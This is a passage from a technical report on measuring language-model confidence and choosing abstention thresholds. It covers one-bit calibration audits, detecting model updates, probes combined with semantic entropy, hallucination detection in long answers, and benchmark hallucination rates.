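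Each request reveals only one bit, but that can be enough to measure calibration over many questions. To estimate the Brier score, the user draws a random threshold T between 0 and 1 for each question. If the right answer is "yes" and the biased model says "no", the question scores 2(1 − T). If the right answer is "no" and the model says "yes", the question scores 2T. Otherwise it scores zero. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.7. Thresholds up to 0.7 give a score of zero, and a threshold of 0.8 gives 0.4. The average over all thresholds is 0.09, which equals the squared error, (1 − 0.7)².

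With 1,000 questions, the random thresholds contribute at most 0.018 to the standard error of the Brier score. Calibration error is harder to estimate. If the estimation errors shrink as fast as the paper's bounds, cutting the mean squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many questions with visible probabilities, but about 316 times as many with one bit per question.

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose real probabilities they could check. With one request per question, it estimated calibration error much more accurately than asking the models for their confidence. Working out each hidden probability through repeated biased requests required four or five requests per question to reach the same accuracy. They also used the single bits to find the temperature that best corrects a model's overconfidence. With about 1,000 questions,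 they achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities.

The audit describes a model's overall calibration and can't identify a particular wrong answer, but the same trick could help with single answers. A system that shows an answer only if P(True) is at least 0.8 doesn't need the exact value. It can ask the model whether the answer is true, add the bias for 0.8 to the "true" token and read the reply. This would take much less compute than drawing ten samples, but it would be only as reliable as P(True) itself.

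The main obstacle is availability. Ellis and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most commercial providers no longer let users bias tokens. OpenAI still lists the setting in its general reference, but support depends on the model. The method also requires the model to always pick the higher-scoring token, which usually means setting the temperature to zero. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 still answers "yes" 37% of the time when the threshold is 0.8. The GPT-6.2 models don't accept a temperature setting, so the method wouldn't work on them as described, and users couldn't apply a corrected temperature either.

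### Noticing when the model changes

A team's chosen threshold may stop working if the provider changes the model. With log-probabilities, the team can detect such changes cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", record the log-probabilities for the first token of its reply, and repeat this many times. They use a statistical test to decide whether the averages have changed, because the values vary slightly even between identical requests.

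The log-probability test distinguished 290 altered versions of five small open models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a text-only method that repeatedly asks the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months. At several providers, they detected likely changes at a rate of about one or two per endpoint per year. Some of these may be changes to hardware or software rather than to the model, and many would not affect a confidence threshold.

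Without log-probabilities, a team can still run a text-only test, but less often. Asking each of the 100 algebra questions ten times, once a week, would cost about $20 a year at the same prices. It would be more useful for the team to use its own questions with known answers, because it could also check whether the threshold still separates right answers from wrong ones.

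## Combining signals and deciding when not to trust an answer

The confidence a system should require before it shows an answer depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer be worth 1, let a wrong one cost c, and let abstention be worth 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, showing it is worth

p − c(1 − p)

on average. This is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). If an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when p is above 0.75. With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with c = 9 it is 0.9. The deduction of t/(1 − t) points that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests is the same rule, solved for the cost.

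Abstaining often has some value because someone else can answer. If that value is v, the threshold for answering rises to (c + v)/(1 + c). For example, if a person can always find the right answer but the time this takes removes 40% of the answer's value, v is 0.6. With c = 3, the system should then answer only when its probability of being correct is above 0.9.

### From a score to a probability

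The rule needs a real probability, so a score that only ranks answers well can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a system has 200 answers, half with a score of 0.95 that are right 80% of the time and half with a score of 0.85 that are right 60% of the time. With c = 3, all 200 scores are above the threshold of 0.75, so the system shows every answer. The first hundred gain 20 points (80 − 3 × 20), but the second hundred lose 60 (60 − 3 × 40), so the system would have done better to decline every question. If we correct the scores to 0.80 and 0.60, it shows only the first hundred and gains 20 points. The correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same.

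To make this correction, a team needs graded questions that it did not use to build the score. One common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve with two parameters to them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

where s is the score. It also works for entropy. If the fit gives a = 2 and b = −1.5, an entropy of 0.60 corresponds to a probability of 0.75, so the system should decline when entropy is higher than that. With more graded answers, a team can instead sort the scores into bins and use the accuracy of each bin.

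Another approach is to skip the probabilities and choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate on the held-out questions below a target. This is simple, but an error target of 25% is not the same as the rule for c = 3, which applies to each answer separately. Suppose 100 answers are right 95% of the time and another 100 are right 60% of the time. Showing all of them gives an error rate of 22.5%, which meets the target and scores 20 points. Showing only the first hundred scores 80. The target limits only the average error rate, so a batch of very reliable answers can hide a batch that does more harm than good.

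Strict targets also take a lot of grading. To be 95% sure that the error rate above a fixed cut-off is below 5%, a team needs to grade at least 59 answers above it and find no errors. If it tries many cut-offs on the same questions and keeps the best one, it needs to grade more answers.

### Semantic entropy with and without a probe

A team that runs its own model can also use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability that the answer is correct. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on graded answers, without changing the language model. The P(IK) classifier of Kadavath and colleagues is related. Running a probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its hidden states anyway.

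Phillips and colleagues tested whether such a probe can catch the confident errors that semantic entropy misses. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the answer options removed). Four small models answered them using the sampling settings from Farquhar and colleagues' study, and a language model graded each main answer. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicted whether the answer would be right. It can therefore stop the system before the model writes anything, but it gives the same score to any answer the model then writes.

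They then trained a logistic regression to combine the probe's output with semantic entropy. The table shows the AUROC of each score, with the average log-probability per token for comparison.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Log-probability | Semantic entropy | Probe | Semantic entropy + probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 64.2% | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| | BioASQ | 48.3% | 0.656 | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
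| | MedicalQA | 22.0% | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 52.3% | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| | BioASQ | 40.4% | 0.663 | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| | MedicalQA | 23.3% | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 55.6% | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| | BioASQ | 36.4% | 0.647 | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| | MedicalQA | 17.3% | 0.635 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
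| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 71.5% | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| | BioASQ | 50.3% | 0.681 | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| | MedicalQA | 23.3% | 0.551 | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

The consistent improvements over entropy-based scores that Phillips and colleagues report hold for log-probability but not for semantic entropy. Adding the probe to log-probability raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 cases, while adding it to semantic entropy lowered AUROC in 7 of the 12. With semantic entropy, the average AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.76 to 0.74 and from 0.70 to 0.69 on the other two datasets. Many of these differences could be noise, since each test set has only 150 questions and the standard deviations are mostly between 0.02 and 0.06.

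Adding semantic entropy to the probe, on the other hand, helped in all 12 cases. The likely reason for this asymmetry is that Phillips and colleagues trained the combination on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe with thousands of weights performs better on its training questions than on new ones, so the combination relies on it too much. This bias may be worse than the mild one they describe. For Ministral on MedicalQA, the combination scored 0.628, when ignoring the probe would have given 0.772. A team can avoid the problem by training the combination on questions the probe has not seen.

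The probe helped most clearly with Qwen on TriviaQA. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, so no entropy cut-off could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Suppose 60% of questions have zero entropy and 8% of those answers are wrong. A system that uses only semantic entropy can't get its error rate below 8% without declining every question. The probe gave these answers different risk scores, and often scored the wrong ones higher.

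### What the combination did to risk and coverage

Phillips and colleagues argue that AUROC is the wrong measure for a system that abstains, because it counts every pair of right and wrong answers equally, while a strict system depends on its few most confident answers. They instead measured how much the area under the risk-coverage curve exceeds that of a perfect ranking, and the gap between the target error rate and the actual one. For targets between 5% and 30%, they set the cut-off on 150 held-out questions and measured the error rate on the test questions. The results are averaged over the four models, and lower is better for both measures.

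| Measure | Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess area | Semantic entropy | 0.094 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| | Probe | 0.103 | 0.186 | 0.236 |
| | Both | 0.078 | 0.162 | 0.224 |
| Gap from target | Semantic entropy | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.411 |
| | Probe | 0.061 | 0.215 | 0.491 |
| | Both | 0.053 | 0.156 | 0.494 |

On trivia, the combination cut the gap between the error rate and its target from 8.4 to 5.3 percentage points, but on the two medical datasets it widened the gap. Phillips and colleagues distrust AUROC, and their detailed plot of Ministral on BioASQ shows why. With the combination, Ministral could answer a useful share of questions at an error rate below 15%, which was not possible with the entropy-based scores. The excess area fell from 0.132 to 0.114, an improvement, even though AUROC worsened from 0.811 to 0.791.

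The very large gaps on MedicalQA don't mean that users would see many wrong answers, because Phillips and colleagues used the model's overall error rate when a cut-off let no answers through. Gemma gets 82.7% of these questions wrong and the average target is about 17.5%, so a system that declined everything would have a gap of about 0.65. The combination's gap for Gemma was 0.657, which means it almost certainly showed no answers. Better scores could help only to a limited extent. Llama is right on 22% of the MedicalQA questions, so even a perfect ranking with an error target of 30% would let it answer at most 31% of them.

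For short factual questions, the most practical version may be one that combines the correctness probe with a second probe trained to predict semantic entropy, since it needs no sampling when in use. Its average AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.82, about the same as semantic entropy with ten samples (0.83), though it was 0.03 to 0.04 lower on the medical datasets.

### Probes and entropy in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, so it is useful to decide which parts to distrust. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. The researchers collected long answers with many names, dates and citations, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each one and label it as supported or not. Each probe learned to predict these labels from a hidden state near the model's last layer. The score for a name,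 date or citation is the highest score of any token in it, because often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual texts, HealthBench contains medical conversations, and MATH contains maths problems. The last two columns show how many errors each method caught when it also flagged 10% of the correct items.

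| Test | AUROC, token entropy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, linear probe | Errors caught, token entropy | Errors caught, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 30% | 65% |
| HealthBench | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 24% | 65% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 55% | 86% |
| MATH | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 32% | 69% |

The probe's advantage was large in long texts and smaller in short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, token entropy did slightly better than the linear probe (0.938 against 0.918). A stronger probe, trained together with small additions to the model's own layers, reached 0.89 to 0.91 on long texts for both models. These additions can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty for such changes.

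Part of the probe's lead may come from the labels. The same pipeline labeled the training answers and the long test answers, and it counted a name as invented when its search found too little information. A probe could learn to flag obscure names, even real ones, because they are harder to find online. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers planted 904 false details in texts based on Wikipedia, the pipeline caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. But the labels can't explain the probe's lead on MATH, which it had not trained on and which has no names to look up.

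Even these probes produce too many false alarms to justify withholding whole answers, so it makes more sense to highlight doubtful passages for a reader to check. Suppose an answer names 30 things, of which 3 are invented. At the setting in the table, the linear probe would flag, on average, about two of the invented names and 2.7 of the 27 real ones. If false alarms were independent, an entirely correct answer with 30 names would have no flags only 4% of the time.

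The researchers also used their probes to stop Llama 3.3 70B partway through its answers to SimpleQA. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy, but achieving a meaningful reduction in errors also removed about half of the right answers. Under the threshold rule with c = 3, showing 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones loses 180 points. A filter that keeps 15 of the right answers has to remove at least 65 of the 70 errors to score as well as declining every question.

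Teams that use a closed model can't read its hidden states, but they may be able to run its text through an open model and read that model's hidden states instead. Probes trained on one model and tested on text from another usually had an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's text. They did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, so the difference would probably be larger for a small open model monitoring a leading commercial one.

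### When the questions change

A threshold can fail on a new subject even if the score separates right and wrong answers as well as before. Llama 3.2 3B got 64% of the TriviaQA questions right and 22% of the MedicalQA questions. The overall odds of a right answer are therefore 1.79 on trivia and 0.28 on the medical questions, which is 6.4 times lower. Suppose trivia answers with a certain score are right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. If the score works the same way in both subjects, dividing 4 by 6.4 gives odds of 0.63, so a medical answer with that score has a 39% chance of being right. With c = 3, each such answer loses about 1.5 points on average. To be 75% sure of a medical answer, the team would have to require a score at which trivia answers are right 95% of the time.

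If only the overall accuracy changes, a team can correct for it with a modest number of graded answers from the new subject, because it has to estimate just one number. The results from Phillips and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy also gets worse at ranking answers. Its AUROC for Llama was 0.884 on trivia but 0.688 on the medical questions, and a new threshold cannot fix that.

Answer length has a similar effect on probes. Linear probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts, however many short examples the researchers used. Probes trained on long texts lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. Teams will be tempted to train on short answers because they are much easier to grade, but the resulting probe will be weaker on reports and summaries.

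The linear probe's AUROC was about the same on HealthBench as on LongFact, although it wasn't trained on the medical prompts. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a threshold chosen on one subject would work on another. Each test's figure for errors caught uses the threshold that gives 10% false alarms on that test, and a team working on a new subject can't know that threshold until it has graded some answers.

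### Where current models set their own threshold

Models also decline questions without an outside filter, so each has its own threshold. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures the result with a set of hard factual questions, scored to discourage the guessing that ordinary grading rewards (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer deducts one and a refusal counts as zero. This is the rule with c = 1, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

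Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or a refusal, when it fails to answer correctly. On the October 2026 version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The company's November 2026 article on the release of GPT-6.2 Astra gives that model a rate of 59%.

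A low rate alone doesn't make a model more useful, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Argon is not among the top three models by points, and the third has 46, so Argon can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. The published figures for Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 are enough to calculate how each would score if errors carried a larger penalty.

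| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partial | Points, c = 0 | Points, c = 1 | Points, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 4.6% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable gives more right answers, and it is the better choice if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a right answer. Above that, Carbon is better. With c = 3, the penalties for Fable's errors cancel almost all the credit for its right answers.

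A user who likes Fable's wider knowledge could add a filter to remove likely errors. To match Carbon's 45 points at c = 3 while keeping 90% of Fable's right answers, the filter would have to remove about three quarters of the wrong ones. On TriviaQA, with 10% of right answers wrongly flagged, the linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 86% of errors and token entropy caught 55%. But neither signal is available for Claude, so the filter would need one of the substitutes that work from text alone.

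### When the model's own threshold moves

Developers change how readily their models guess from one version to the next. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*), and its successor's rate was 38 percentage points lower (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is a step back, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

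Such a change can make a team's filter look broken when the system has improved. Suppose the old model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. A filter catches 30 of its 40 errors because they have low confidence. The new model declines those 30 questions and answers the other 70 as before. The error rate among its answers falls from 40% to 14% (10 of 70), but the 10 remaining errors all have high confidence, so the filter catches none of them. If the filter also stops a few right answers, it now does more harm than good. After an update, a team should compare the whole system with and without the filter, counting refusals, before it moves the threshold.
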